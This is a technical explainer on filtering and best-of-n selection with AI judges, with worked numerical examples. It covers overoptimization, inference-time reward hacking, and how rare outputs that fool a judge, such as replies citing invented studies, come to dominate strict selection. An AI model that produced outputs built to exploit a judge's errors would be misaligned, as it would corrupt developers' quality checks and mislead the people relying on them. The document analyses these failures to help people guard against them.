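# How hard to select on an AI judge's scores: cutoffs, best-of-n and the exploitation of judge errors

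## Selecting on the scores of an imperfect judge

AI developers routinely use one AI model to rate the work of another. A judge here is any model that scores items for quality or alignment, and an item may be a chatbot's reply, a solution to a programming problem or a document in a training set. The developer keeps the items with high scores and drops the rest. This costs far less than human review and lets the developer sort millions of items without anyone reading them.

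An item can reach the top of the ranking because it is good or because the judge overrated it, and the score alone does not show which. Selecting harder raises the average score of the items that remain, but it also raises the proportion that are overrated. Their actual quality may therefore rise more slowly than their scores, stop rising, or fall.

### How a judge arrives at a number

A reward model is a language model that developers have retrained to output a number instead of text. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) uses the standard kind. To train one, developers collect people's preferences between two answers to the same prompt. They then add a small output layer, called a scalar head, to a language model and train the whole model so that the preferred answer tends to get the higher number. *Many Voices, One Reward* (2026) identifies the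 statistical model behind this training as Bradley–Terry, in which the difference between two scores gives the probability that a person prefers one answer to the other. Because only differences count, adding five points to every score would change nothing, and a reward of 2.3 means little without the scores of other answers.

A classifier answers a yes-or-no question, and its score is usually the estimated probability of "yes". In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic looked for documents containing dangerous information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They trained a small language model on examples labelled harmful or harmless. They also tried a much cheaper classifier that looks only at words and pairs of neighbouring words, and a large general model given only written instructions. The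 large model cost too much to run over a whole training corpus, so they used the small language model to scan it.

That large model was a prompted judge, an ordinary language model that reads an item along with instructions and returns a verdict. Li, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in the survey *From Generation to Judgment*, note that such a judge may see one item, a pair or a longer list, and may return a score, a ranking or a choice. In *Conditional misalignment* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-4o reads an answer and returns an alignment score from 0 to 100. The item can also be much larger. In Chen's *Alignment Forecasting* (2026), a language model reads a training dataset and rates how strongly the data would push a model towards misbehaviour.

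Many prompts include a rubric, a list of criteria that the judge applies one at a time. The rubric judge in *ActReview* (2026), a project on generating peer reviews, gives each requirement a whole-number score from 1 to 5. Software then rescales these scores to a 0–1 range and combines them, using preset weights that count some requirements more than others. The final score therefore depends on those weights as well as on the judge's scores.

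The boundaries between types of AI judge are not sharp. *RightDiff* (2026) distinguishes prompted judges and reward models with a single numerical output from generative reward models, which write out a judgment before giving a preference. Developers also train general language models specifically to judge. The type of judge used in an experiment still matters, because a reward model learns its standard from thousands of comparisons while a prompted judge interprets a few paragraphs of instructions, and there is no strong reason to expect the two to fail on the same items.

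### Where the scores select

Suppose a developer has 100 questions and a chat model that writes ten replies to each, 1,000 replies in all. A prompted judge rates every reply from 1 to 10 for honesty, using a short rubric that covers whether the reply states anything false and whether it admits what it does not know. Twenty replies get a 10, 60 get a 9 and 120 get an 8. The average score across all 1,000 replies is 5.5.

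Suppose the developer wants honest examples for training and applies a cutoff, keeping every reply that scores 8 or more. This leaves 200 replies from only 60 of the 100 questions, because no reply to the other 40 reached 8. The cutoff has raised the average score, but it has also changed the mix of topics, which the developer may not have intended.

Real filters look much like this one. For the legal models in *LegalOne* (2026), a general language model scores each training example from 1 to 10 on several dimensions, and the developers discard an example if its overall score or any subscore is below 7. The cutoff is a poor guide to how much a filter removes. The filter in *DKL* (2026), a study of teaching models new knowledge, keeps a question–answer pair only if the judge gives it a perfect 10, but 313 of the 425 pairs on one book survived because the judge gave so many tens.

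Some filters remove the high scorers, as Chen and colleagues did when they scored documents for harm. Others check how an AI assistant behaves. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) wanted training transcripts in which an assistant has an opportunity to misbehave and declines it. They used a prompted judge to pick these out, and in a separate attempt they filtered by the score of a preference model (another name for a reward model).

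A judge can also select replies while a system is in use. When a user asks one of the 100 questions, the chat model writes ten replies, the judge scores them all, and the user sees only the one with the highest score. This is best-of-n, with n equal to ten. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, describes it as reranking, which requires no extra training and leaves the chat model unchanged. Best-of-n compares a reply only with other replies to the same question, so the user still gets an answer on the 40 questions where no reply scored 8 or higher, even if the best reply scored only 5.

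*Scaling Reasoning Tokens via RL and Parallel Thinking* (2026) describes a competitive programming system in which a model works on a problem in many independent threads. The same model then checks the candidate solutions several times, and the system returns the one with the most favourable verdicts. Vote counts often tie, and the system breaks ties in favour of solutions that needed less revision. Developers often combine a judge with a more objective test. According to the trade publication R&D World, Anthropic produced one of its 2025 results on a software-repair benchmark by sampling several attempts in parallel, discarding any that broke the visible tests, and using an internal scoring model to choose among the rest.

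The winners of best-of-n can become training data. The developer in the example might save the top reply to each question and train the chat model on all 100, hoping that it will learn to produce such replies at the first attempt. Practitioners call this rejection-sampling fine-tuning. Many also add a cutoff. In *RubricHub* (2026), several models answer each query, the answers are scored against a rubric, and the highest-scoring one goes into the training set if it passes a threshold. With a threshold of 8, the honesty example would yield 60 training replies. *Hy-Embodied-VLM-1.0* (2026), a report on a model that interprets images for robots and other physical agents, starts from four attempts per query. An attempt must reach the right answer, and a language-model critic must find its reasoning coherent, free of repetition and grounded in the picture.

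A judge's mistake has different consequences in these settings. When best-of-n serves an overrated reply, one user gets a bad answer. When the same reply enters a training set, the model may learn whatever made it look good and repeat it for everyone. (Developers also use judge scores as the reward in reinforcement learning, which adjusts the model after each batch of scored outputs. Selection only chooses among items that already exist.)

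### Judge score and true quality

The developer in the example wants honest replies and uses the judge's scores to find them. The judge score is the number that the judge gives, while true quality is what the developer wants the selected items to have, whether or not anyone can measure it. For example, one reply might admit that it cannot find a source and get a 6, while another cites a nonexistent study in a frank and careful tone and gets a 9 from a judge that cannot look the study up. The first reply has higher true quality because it is more honest.

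True quality is often expensive to measure and sometimes impossible to. Developers instead use trusted labels, which are more reliable ratings from a careful person, an automatic checker or a stronger model, but they can usually afford them only for a small sample. Researchers who need many labels sometimes treat a stronger judge's scores as true quality throughout an experiment. Gao and colleagues used a large "gold" reward model this way because human comparisons would have cost too much. They acknowledge that this design leaves out one source of error, the difference between the labels and what people actually want. Human raters can also prefer an answer that only looks right.

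The general worry is known as Goodhart's law, which holds that once people base decisions on a measure, it becomes a less reliable guide to what it stood for. The British economist Charles Goodhart argued in a paper on British monetary policy, written for a conference in Sydney in July 1975, that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it". The Reserve Bank of Australia, which published the proceedings, credits that paper with the first reference to the law. Keith Hoskin gave the law its modern form in 1996, and a year later the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern wrote the familiar wording: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

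Selection can trigger Goodhart's law without anyone changing their behaviour, unlike in most everyday examples, such as teachers drilling pupils for the test. The 1,000 replies were finished before the judge scored any of them, and nobody wrote them to score well. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) traces this version of the problem to selection bias. A measure can track the goal well across a whole pool but poorly within the top one percent. The honesty scores may separate good replies from bad ones quite reliably across the full range from 1 to 10. Among the replies that scored 8, 9 or 10, a one-point difference may be mostly judge error, and a strict cutoff selects on those differences.

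### Three outcomes that are easy to confuse

Suppose the developer tightens the cutoff step by step and, at each step, has careful people rate the surviving replies on the same 1-to-10 scale. The invented numbers below show three possible outcomes, with the same judge scores in each.

| Replies kept | Number | Average judge score | True quality: gain overstated | True quality: gain levels off | True quality: gain reverses |
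|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 1,000 | 5.5 | 5.5 | 5.5 | 5.5 |
| 6 or more | 500 | 7.3 | 6.4 | 6.4 | 6.4 |
| 8 or more | 200 | 8.5 | 7.0 | 7.0 | 7.0 |
| Only 10 | 20 | 10.0 | 7.7 | 7.0 | 5.9 |

Overstatement is the mildest of these. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues, 2025) compares it to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bid tends to come from someone who overestimated the item's worth, so the winner overpays. Similarly, a top-scoring reply probably owes part of its score to a lucky error. But Gao and colleagues show that if a judge's errors are well-behaved random noise, unrelated to quality, true quality still rises with the score, only by less than the score suggests. The developer should therefore distrust the 10.0 as an estimate of quality, but overstatement alone is no reason to relax the cutoff.

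When the gain levels off, selecting for still higher scores neither helps nor harms the goal. El-Mhamdi and Hoang call this the weak form of Goodhart's law. In the example, moving the cutoff from 8 to 10 discards 180 replies that were just as honest as the 20 it keeps. This wastes usable training data. With best-of-n, the waste is in generating extra samples that do not improve the answer.

Overoptimization refers only to the reversal, where judge scores keep rising while true quality falls. In the last column, true quality peaks at a cutoff of 8. Above that cutoff, a large share of the twenty replies with perfect scores are like the one with the invented study. The twenty are still slightly better than the unselected pool, at 5.9 against 5.5, so a developer who compared only those two figures could easily miss the decline from the peak.

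Researchers do not apply these distinctions consistently. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) illustrates overoptimization with a curve on which true preference "saturates or decreases", so the term covers both levelling off and reversal. Gao and colleagues define overoptimization by harm to the true objective but sometimes measure it by the gap between judge score and gold score, which also opens when quality is still rising, but more slowly than the judge score. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, add a "benign" case, in which the measure stops correlating with the goal among the selected items while the goal keeps improving. A judge that can barely rank the selected items may therefore still have been useful for selecting them, and a failed correlation check among the top-scoring items does not establish that selection has gone too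 far.

Not every judge leads to a reversal. Khalaf and colleagues list four ways true quality can change as selection gets stricter: it can improve steadily, rise and then fall, fall and then rise, or decline from the start. In the last case the developer would do better not to select at all. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026), which covers tasks whose answers are either correct or incorrect, also finds four patterns for best-of-n, including steady improvement.

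### The question of how hard to select

The first three rows of the table are identical in every scenario, so a developer who had tested only the milder cutoffs could not tell which column applied, and could never find out from the judge scores. The practical question is then how hard to select with a given judge and pool. "How hard" refers to selection strength, which is how far the kept items have shifted from the pool towards high judge scores.

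How hard to select depends as much on the pool of responses as on the judge. A judge that mistakes invented studies for real ones does little damage if the chat model almost never invents them, but the same judge and cutoff could do a good deal of harm after a switch to a chat model that often does. Too much caution can also sacrifice real gains. In the column where the gain is merely overstated, a developer who stops at 8 for fear of a reversal gives up the improvement from 7.0 to 7.7.

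## How to measure selection strength

"Keep everything that scores 8 or more" and "take the best of ten" both select on judge scores, but the 8 is a score and the 10 is a number of samples. To compare the two rules, a developer has to work out which items each one makes more common in the pool, and by how much.

Raw scores are a poor unit for measuring selection strength because best-of-n depends only on their order. For example, multiplying every score by a positive constant does not change which item it picks (Sriraman and Block, 2026, *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*). The first step is therefore to rank the pool and give each item a percentile u between 0 and 1, the share of the pool that scores below it.

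### What each rule does to the pool

A cutoff with keep fraction p removes everything below u = 1 − p. The survivors then make up the whole selection, so each one's share grows by a factor of 1/p. If p is 10 percent, each surviving item becomes ten times as common.

Best-of-n works more gradually. An item at percentile u wins if the other n − 1 samples all score lower, which happens with probability u^(n−1). The item could be any one of the n samples, so its share changes by a factor of n·u^(n−1).

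With best-of-10, an item at the very top of the pool is ten times as common among the winners as in the pool, one at the 90th percentile is about four times as common, and one at the median is about one-fiftieth as common. Items above roughly the 77th percentile become more common, and items below it become rarer. About 65 percent of winners come from the top tenth of the pool, and a 10 percent cutoff would have discarded the remaining third or so.

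### Amplification, KL divergence and score gain

The simplest summary of these factors is the largest one, the maximum amplification, which is 1/p for a cutoff and n for best-of-n. Suppose one reply in 1,000 cites an invented study, and the judge gives all such replies its highest scores. Keeping the top 10 percent raises their share to one in 100, and best-of-10 raises it almost as far. Neither rule can raise the share above one in 100, whatever errors the judge makes. *Efficient Best-of-N policy evaluation for inference-time alignment* (2026) proves that the best-of-n factor stays between 0 and n even when scores tie. The maximum amplification is also the average number of items the developer must score for each one kept.

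KL divergence uses an average instead of a maximum. It is the average, over the selected items, of the natural logarithm of the factor by which each item's share grew or shrank. It is measured in nats and is zero if selection changed nothing. Under a cutoff that keeps a fraction p of the items, every survivor has the same factor, so the KL divergence is log(1/p). Under best-of-n, the logarithm for an item at score quantile u is log n + (n−1)·log u. *Predicting Human-Gain Curves under Local Proxy Optimization from Repeated Ratings* (Choi, Nam and Lee, 2026) shows that log u averages −1/n among the winners, which gives a KL divergence of log n − (n−1)/n.

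The third measure is how far selection raises the average judge score, in standard deviations of the pool's scores. Plant and animal breeders call this selection intensity. Walsh (2020), in *Short-Term Selection Response*, explains why they divide by the standard deviation. Keeping the top 20 percent raises the average by 2.8 units in a population with variance 4 but by 1.4 units in a population with variance 1, though the selection is equally strict. Dividing by the standard deviation also suits reward models, because their units are arbitrary.

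If the scores follow a normal distribution, the gain from a cutoff is the height of the bell curve at the cutoff divided by p, the fraction kept. For the top 10 percent, the height is 0.1755, so the gain is 1.755. For best-of-n, the gain is the expected highest value among n draws from a standard normal distribution, which is n∫z·Φ(z)^(n−1)·φ(z)dz, where φ(z) is the height of the curve at z and Φ(z) is the share of the distribution below z. A table from the University of Washington lists 0.564 for two draws and 1.539 for ten.

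| Rule | Maximum amplification | KL divergence (nats) | Score gain (standard deviations) | Chance of outscoring a random pool item |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep 50% | 2 | 0.69 | 0.80 | 75% |
| Keep 10% | 10 | 2.30 | 1.75 | 95% |
| Keep 1% | 100 | 4.61 | 2.67 | 99.5% |
| Best-of-2 | 2 | 0.19 | 0.56 | 67% |
| Best-of-10 | 10 | 1.40 | 1.54 | 91% |
| Best-of-100 | 100 | 3.62 | 2.51 | 99% |

The last column uses 1 − p/2 for a cutoff and n/(n+1) for best-of-n, both from *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024). To see why the second formula holds, suppose you draw n + 1 items and set one aside as the opponent. Each item is equally likely to be the best, so the opponent wins with probability 1/(n+1) and the best of the other n wins with probability n/(n+1).

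The cutoff equivalent to a given best-of-n depends on how selection strength is measured. Best-of-10 matches a 10 percent cutoff on maximum amplification, about 15 percent on score gain, and about 25 percent on KL divergence. For the same number of scored items, a cutoff gives a larger score gain and moves the selected items further from the pool's distribution.

The gain in judge score grows very slowly as selection gets stricter. *Accurate approximation of the expected value, standard deviation, and probability density function* (Balakrishnan, Rychtář and colleagues, 2024) approximates the best-of-n gain as (0.2069·ln ln n + 0.942)^4, for n up to 100 million. Going from 10 samples to 100 adds about one standard deviation, going from 100 to 1,000 adds 0.7, and going from 1,000 to 10,000 adds 0.6. Each step multiplies the sampling compute and the maximum amplification by ten. Cutoffs behave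 similarly. Groen Kennisnet's *From selected proportion to selection intensity* shows that tightening a cutoff from 1 percent to 0.01 percent raises the gain from 2.67 to 3.96 standard deviations, while the maximum amplification rises from 100 to 10,000. At the strict end, selecting harder therefore raises the judge score a little but allows a much larger increase in any rare flaw that the judge scores highly.

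All these gains are in the judge score. Breeders distinguish the improvement among the selected parents from the improvement in their offspring, which they call the response. Walsh warns that "one can get lots of selection but no response".

### When the KL formula is only an upper bound

The formula log n − (n−1)/n is common in research on best-of-n, and Gao and colleagues used it in their experiments. It is exact when scores never tie. OpenAI's *Measuring Goodhart's law* states this condition as having no point masses, meaning that no single outcome has a noticeable probability. Beirami and colleagues proved that in general the formula is only an upper bound.

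Their simplest example is a model with two equally likely outputs, one of which the judge prefers. Best-of-n can at most return the preferred output every time, which doubles its probability. The true KL divergence therefore never exceeds log 2, or 0.69 nats, but the formula gives 1.40 at n = 10 and 3.62 at n = 100, and keeps rising with n.

Long replies rarely cause this problem, because a model almost never writes the same one twice. If no reply has a probability above δ, and no two replies share a score, the formula is too high by at most 2n(n−1)δ. For best-of-100 with no reply likelier than one in a million, the error is at most about 0.02 nats. But for a prompt with a short factual answer, "What is the capital of France?", Beirami and colleagues found the formula clearly too high by n = 20.

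Replies with different wording can also tie on score. Such ties matter more for prompted judges, which tend to give round numbers, than for reward models, which output decimals. Choi and colleagues measured the effect of ties on 1,600 machine-written summaries, using best-of-64 on the whole pool. The KL divergence was 3.17 nats with an automatic word-overlap score that almost never tied, as the formula predicts. It was 3.00 with GPT-4o's scores. It was typically only 1.27 with one person's ratings on a 1-to-5 scale, because so many summaries shared the top rating.

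Ties at the top score limit how strongly best-of-n can select. Suppose 2 percent of a pool scores a perfect 10 and the system breaks ties at random. As n grows, best-of-n approaches a cutoff that keeps the top 2 percent, because the system can only pick evenly among the tens. The maximum amplification cannot exceed 50, and at n = 100 it is about 43. A developer who reports only n, or the KL formula, would overstate the selection strength.

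### Why KL divergence misleads across methods

KL divergence rises steadily with selection strength within one method, which makes it a convenient horizontal axis for plots, but it can be badly misleading when comparing methods. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning led to a far larger KL divergence than best-of-n for the same improvement. Best-of-n stays close to the original model, and its KL divergence grows roughly with log n. In reinforcement learning, each step starts from the model produced by the last step, and without a KL penalty the divergence grows roughly with the square of the number of steps.

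OpenAI reported that in tasks such as summarization, reinforcement learning could typically reach about 10 nats before the true objective began to fall. Best-of-n would need around 60,000 samples to reach 10 nats. By the approximation above, choosing the best of those samples would raise the average judge score by 4.3 standard deviations, but 10 nats of reinforcement learning would not necessarily raise it by the same amount.

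KL divergence counts every change in the output, including changes that do not affect the score. Suppose a model uses British spelling in half its replies, and spelling does not affect the judge's scores. Training the model to use British spelling every time produces a KL divergence of log 2, or 0.69 nats, without raising the average score. A cutoff that discards the worse half of the pool produces the same KL divergence but raises the average score by 0.80 standard deviations. Gao and colleagues add that a tiny, well-aimed change can alter behaviour substantially with very little KL divergence.

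If scores are normally distributed, a method with a given KL divergence can raise the average by at most √(2·KL) standard deviations. At 1.40 nats the limit is 1.67. Best-of-10 comes close with 1.54, while a cutoff with the same KL divergence, which keeps about the top 25 percent, gains only 1.28. Trained models can fall much further short of the limit. Choi and colleagues trained a model on pairs of its own replies that one reward model had ranked, then measured the improvement with a second reward model. The gain was about half what they got by reweighting the original replies by score to the same KL divergence.

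KL divergence is an average, so it can also hide a large amplification of a few items. Best-of-10 and the 25 percent cutoff both come to about 1.4 nats, but the cutoff makes an item at most about four times as common, while best-of-10 can make one ten times as common. Sriraman and Block use an alternative called coverage, the share of the output whose probability has grown by at least a chosen factor. At a factor of five, coverage is about 54 percent for best-of-10 and zero for the cutoff. For a developer worried about a rare and serious flaw, maximum amplification or coverage is probably a better guide than KL divergence.

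### One cutoff for all prompts, or selection within each prompt

The formulas work for any pool, whether it holds the replies to every prompt or to just one. Which pool a developer ranks can matter more than the choice of p or n, because some prompts are easier and get higher scores whatever the model writes.

Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, had GPT-5 score four replies to each of 5,000 real user prompts. Differences between prompts accounted for 74 percent of the variance in scores, and differences between replies to the same prompt for 26 percent. If the scores were normally distributed with those proportions, keeping the top 10 percent of the whole pool would raise the average score by 1.75 standard deviations. About 1.30 of that would come from favouring high-scoring prompts and 0.46 from favouring better replies to the same prompt.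 Keeping the top 10 percent within each prompt would raise the average by only 0.89, but all of that would come from better replies. The pool-wide cutoff would therefore raise the average score about twice as much, but its gain from better replies would be about half as large.

KL divergence divides in the same way, into a change in the mix of prompts and a change within prompts. In the honesty example, the cutoff at 8 kept a fifth of the replies, so the KL divergence is log 5, or 1.61 nats. At least 0.51 nats of that comes from the change in the mix of questions, because only 60 of the 100 questions remained. The share is larger if the kept replies were unevenly spread among the 60.

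Plant breeders met the same problem in fields where some patches of soil are better than others. Walsh describes Gardner's 1961 proposal to divide the field into blocks and keep the best plants from each, so that a plant competes only with neighbours in similar soil. The disadvantage for a developer is that selection within prompts keeps a prompt's best reply even when all its replies are bad. A training set does not need an example from every prompt, so it may be sensible to drop prompts with no good reply.

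Some pipelines take the best of n and then apply a cutoff, so quoting only the cutoff understates how hard they select. *The Format is the Filter* (Gondara, Novikova and colleagues, 2026) started from 15,406 replies to 4,000 prompts, took the highest-scoring reply to each prompt, and then kept the top 10, 25 or 50 percent of those winners. The 10 percent setting left 400 replies, which is 2.6 percent of the original pool, for a maximum amplification of about 39.

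Selection strength also depends on whether the pool is a saved list or everything the model might have written. Picking the top reply from a list of ten keeps 10 percent of the list, which is 2.30 nats. Measured against everything the model might have written, the same pick is best-of-10, at 1.40 nats. The second figure is lower because the ten replies were a random draw, and the best of them may not be especially good compared with the model's other possible replies.

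### How a coarse scale limits the choice

A developer can only put a cutoff between two different scores. The three strictest cutoffs in the honesty example keep 2, 8 or 20 percent of the replies, with maximum amplifications of 50, 12.5 and 5. To keep exactly 10 percent, the developer would have to take every reply that scored 9 or 10 and choose some of the 8s at random.

Generous judges leave even less room for strict selection. In the *DKL* filter, so many question–answer pairs got a perfect 10 that the strictest possible cutoff still keeps 74 percent of the pool. That cutoff applies 0.31 nats of selection, less than half the strength of discarding the bottom half. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) found that prompted judges often gave more than 8 out of 10 to the better reply in a pair and only slightly less to the worse one, so the scores bunch together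 near the top of the scale, where a strict cutoff has to separate them.

A longer scale helps less than one might expect. When Gondara and colleagues asked three prompted judges for scores from 0 to 100, the judges used only 33 to 37 of the 101 values and strongly preferred multiples of five. Because they used some values much more often than others, the scale was equivalent to 7 to 12 equally used levels, compared with 3 or 4 for a 1-to-5 scale. Even on the 0-to-100 scale, two or more replies tied for the top score in 40 to 47 percent of prompts. With a simple accept-or-reject verdict, ties occurred in 77 or 78 percent of prompts, so most of the final picks were random.

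Asking the judge to compare two replies directly produces far fewer ties than scoring them separately. In Landesberg's test on 7,000 pairs, direct comparison reduced the share of ties from 60 percent to 4 percent. However, Gondara and colleagues found that the order of the replies biased all three of their judges, though not all towards the same position.

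## Which judge errors selection magnifies

Two judges can agree with careful human raters equally often across a pool, yet best-of-100 selection may help with one and hurt with the other. The effect depends on which items each judge gets wrong and where it ranks them.

The effect of selection on true quality depends on one curve, Q(u), the average true quality of the items at percentile u of the judge's scores. A cutoff that keeps the top fraction p of the pool yields the plain average of Q over that fraction. Best-of-n yields an average of Q over the whole pool, weighted by n·u^(n−1) from the previous section. *Whether or Where?* (Gui, Shao and colleagues, 2026) proves that true quality, plotted against n, cannot change direction more often than Q does. A larger n can therefore lower true quality only if Q falls somewhere. For large n, the fall that matters is near the top, since at n =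 64 about half the winners already come from above the 99th percentile.

### Random error shrinks the gain but does not reverse it

The simplest kind of judge error is noise that has nothing to do with quality. Suppose the score is S = X + Z, where X is true quality, Z is the error, both are normally distributed, and the two are independent. When two quantities are jointly normal, the expected value of one given the other is a straight line, with a slope equal to their covariance divided by the variance of the known one. The covariance of X with S is Var(X), because Z contributes nothing to it, and the variance of S is Var(X) + Var(Z). Therefore

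E[X | S = s] = E[X] + (s − E[S]) · Var(X) / (Var(X) + Var(Z))

The final fraction lies between 0 and 1 and is the same however high the score already is. Each extra point of score therefore brings less than a point of quality, but quality never falls as the score rises. If noise varies as much as quality does, the fraction is one half. This roughly matches the "gain overstated" column of the honesty example, where keeping replies that scored 8 or more raised the average score by 3.0 and true quality by 1.5.

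Measured in standard deviations, the gain in quality equals the gain in score multiplied by the correlation between score and quality. With a correlation of 0.5, best-of-10 raises the score by 1.54 standard deviations and quality by 0.77, while best-of-100 raises them by 2.51 and 1.25. Gui and colleagues prove that quality never falls with n, whatever its distribution, if the noise is independent of quality and log-concave. Log-concave distributions, such as the normal, have tails that thin out at least as fast as an exponential.

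Gao and colleagues derive the same formula and describe selection pressure as split between quality and noise in proportion to their variances. They call this effect regressional Goodhart, a term from a 2018 taxonomy by David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant that includes three other types. Extremal Goodhart occurs when a measure stops tracking the goal at extreme values. Causal Goodhart occurs when someone changes the measure in a way that does not affect the goal, and adversarial Goodhart occurs when someone exploits the measure for their own ends. Choosing from a finished pool mostly involves the regressional and extremal types. The adversarial type becomes relevant if the people or models that wrote the items had information about what the judge rewards.

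In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the gold score eventually fell as the judge score rose. The kind of noise assumed in the formula cannot cause this decline, so they concluded that either the noise had a different distribution or another type of Goodhart effect occurred.

### Rare faults that reach the top

A fault can send an item to the top of the ranking whatever its quality, such as an invented study that the judge takes for a real one. If a share e of the pool has this fault, a cutoff that keeps a larger fraction p keeps every faulty item, so their share of the survivors is e/p. Best-of-n returns a faulty item whenever at least one of the n samples has the fault. The probability that none has it is (1−e)^n, so the faulty share of winners is 1 − (1−e)^n, which is at most n·e.

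When the maximum amplification is tenfold, a cutoff and best-of-n multiply a rare fault almost equally. When it is a hundredfold, the cutoff can multiply the fault noticeably more. If 0.5 percent of the pool is faulty, a 1 percent cutoff gives 50 percent faulty items, while best-of-100 gives 39 percent, because some sets of 100 samples contain two or more faulty items and can return only one.

Now put the noise and the fault together. Suppose 99.5 percent of the pool consists of ordinary items, whose quality averages 0 with a standard deviation of 1 and has a correlation of 0.5 with the judge score. The other 0.5 percent fool the judge into a top score and have a quality of −3. Let g(n) be the score gain from best-of-n, in standard deviations. An ordinary winner then has an average quality of 0.5·g(n), and the average over all winners is

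(1−e)^n · 0.5·g(n) − 3·[1 − (1−e)^n]

For n = 13, g is 1.668, so an ordinary winner averages 0.834. The chance that all 13 samples are free of the fault is 0.995^13, or 0.937. The average quality is therefore 0.937 × 0.834 − 0.063 × 3, or 0.59. For n = 100, an ordinary winner's average rises to 1.254, but the chance that all the samples are free of the fault drops to 0.606. The average quality is then 0.606 × 1.254 − 0.394 × 3, or −0.42.

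With a cutoff, the faulty items take e/p of the places and the highest-scoring ordinary items fill the rest. These ordinary survivors are the top q = (p − e)/(1 − e) of all ordinary items, and their average quality is half the score gain for a keep fraction of q. At p = 9 percent, the faulty share is 5.6 percent and q is 8.5 percent, so the score gain is 1.83 and the ordinary survivors' average quality is 0.914. The average quality of all survivors is 0.944 × 0.914 − 0.056 × 3, or 0.70. At p = 1 percent, half the survivors are faulty, and the average falls to 0.5 × 1.445 − 0.5 × 3, or −0.78.

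| Rule | Faulty share of picks | Average quality of ordinary picks | Average quality of all picks |
|---|---|---|---|
| No selection | 0.5% | 0.00 | −0.02 |
| Best-of-2 | 1.0% | 0.28 | 0.25 |
| Best-of-13 | 6.3% | 0.83 | 0.59 |
| Best-of-50 | 22% | 1.12 | 0.21 |
| Best-of-100 | 39% | 1.25 | −0.42 |
| Keep 50% | 1.0% | 0.40 | 0.37 |
| Keep 9% | 5.6% | 0.91 | 0.70 |
| Keep 2% | 25% | 1.26 | 0.20 |
| Keep 1% | 50% | 1.45 | −0.78 |

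True quality peaks near n = 13 for best-of-n and near p = 9 percent for a cutoff, although the judge score keeps rising in both cases. The peak comes where the benefit of one more sample equals its risk. A 14th sample would raise the quality of an ordinary winner by about 0.018, but it also has a 0.5 percent chance of replacing a winner of quality 0.85 or so with an item of quality −3, an expected loss of about 0.019. The benefit shrinks with each further sample and the risk does not, so a fault of this kind always produces a peak at some n.

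A more accurate judge hardly changes the n at which quality peaks. If the correlation on ordinary items rises from 0.5 to 0.7, the best n rises only from 13 to 15, although quality at the peak improves from 0.59 to 0.91. If the correlation stays at 0.5 but the fault becomes a tenth as common, the best n rises to about 85 and quality there to 1.05. A developer who wants to select hard can therefore gain more from finding and removing a rare fault than from improving the judge in general.

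The effect also depends on how the fault is spread across prompts. The example assumes that any prompt can produce it. Suppose instead that it occurs on only 1 percent of prompts but affects half the replies to each of them. The fault still makes up 0.5 percent of the pool, but best-of-n can return it on at most 1 percent of prompts, however large n is. A cutoff across the whole pool has no such limit, and at p = 1 percent half the replies it keeps would still be faulty.

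Rare faults are also hard to find by testing mild selection. Gui and colleagues prove that if two judges' Q curves differ only in the top fraction δ of the ranking, quality under best-of-n differs by at most n·δ times the full range of quality. A problem confined to the top 0.1 percent can therefore change the result at n = 10 by no more than 1 percent of that range. Quality might rise steadily up to n = 10 and still collapse by n = 1,000.

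### Errors that many items share

Some systematic errors are common. Prompted judges tend to favour longer answers, polished formatting and text written by the same model as the judge. Nearly every item in the pool has some length and style, so these biases raise or lower many scores a little. They don't necessarily cause a reversal, but they change which items the developer selects.

Suppose a judge's score for a reply is the sum of quality, length and random noise, all independent and with equal variance. Keeping the top 10 percent of replies raises the average score by 1.75 standard deviations. Average quality and length each rise by 1.75/√3, or about one, of their own standard deviations. The random errors differ from reply to reply, so a model trained on the selected replies has no common pattern to learn from them. But most of those replies are longer than average, and the model will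 probably learn to write longer ones. If length beyond some point makes answers worse, quality can also start to fall as selection gets harder.

Correcting the scores for this kind of bias does not always help. Landesberg recalibrated the scores of five prompted judges against reference scores, using reply length as an extra input. The correlation with the reference scores rose by 38 percent on average. However, when two replies to the same prompt had different scores, the higher-scoring reply was the better one 3.7 percentage points less often after the adjustment than before.

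### Heavy-tailed errors

Selection can also fail without any identifiable fault, if very large errors are common enough. A distribution is heavy-tailed if its extreme values become rare more slowly than any exponential. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) defines this formally as the probability of exceeding x, multiplied by e^(tx), growing without limit for every positive t. A power law in which the chance of exceeding x falls as 1/x³ meets this condition, but the normal distribution does not.

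If the cutoff is a score of 5, an item of quality 2 needs an error of at least 3 to pass, and an item of quality 0 needs an error of at least 5. If errors follow a standard normal distribution, the better item is about 4,700 times as likely to pass. Under the power law, where the chance of an error above x falls as 1/x³, it is only (5/3)³, or about 4.6, times as likely. With a cutoff of 100, the two items need errors of at least 98 and 100. Under the power law the better one is then only 6 percent more likely to pass, so the cutoff selects almost entirely on luck.

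Kwa and colleagues prove that in such cases the average quality of the items above the cutoff returns to the pool average as the cutoff rises, a result they call catastrophic Goodhart. The proof requires the error to be independent of quality, to meet a technical condition slightly stronger than being heavy-tailed, and to have a sufficiently heavier tail than quality. Such errors therefore waste the selection effort, but unlike the faulty items in the worked example, they do not leave the developer with something worse than the pool. They also prove that average quality above the cutoff grows without limit if the errors are independent of quality, their tail thins out fast enough, and quality has no upper limit.

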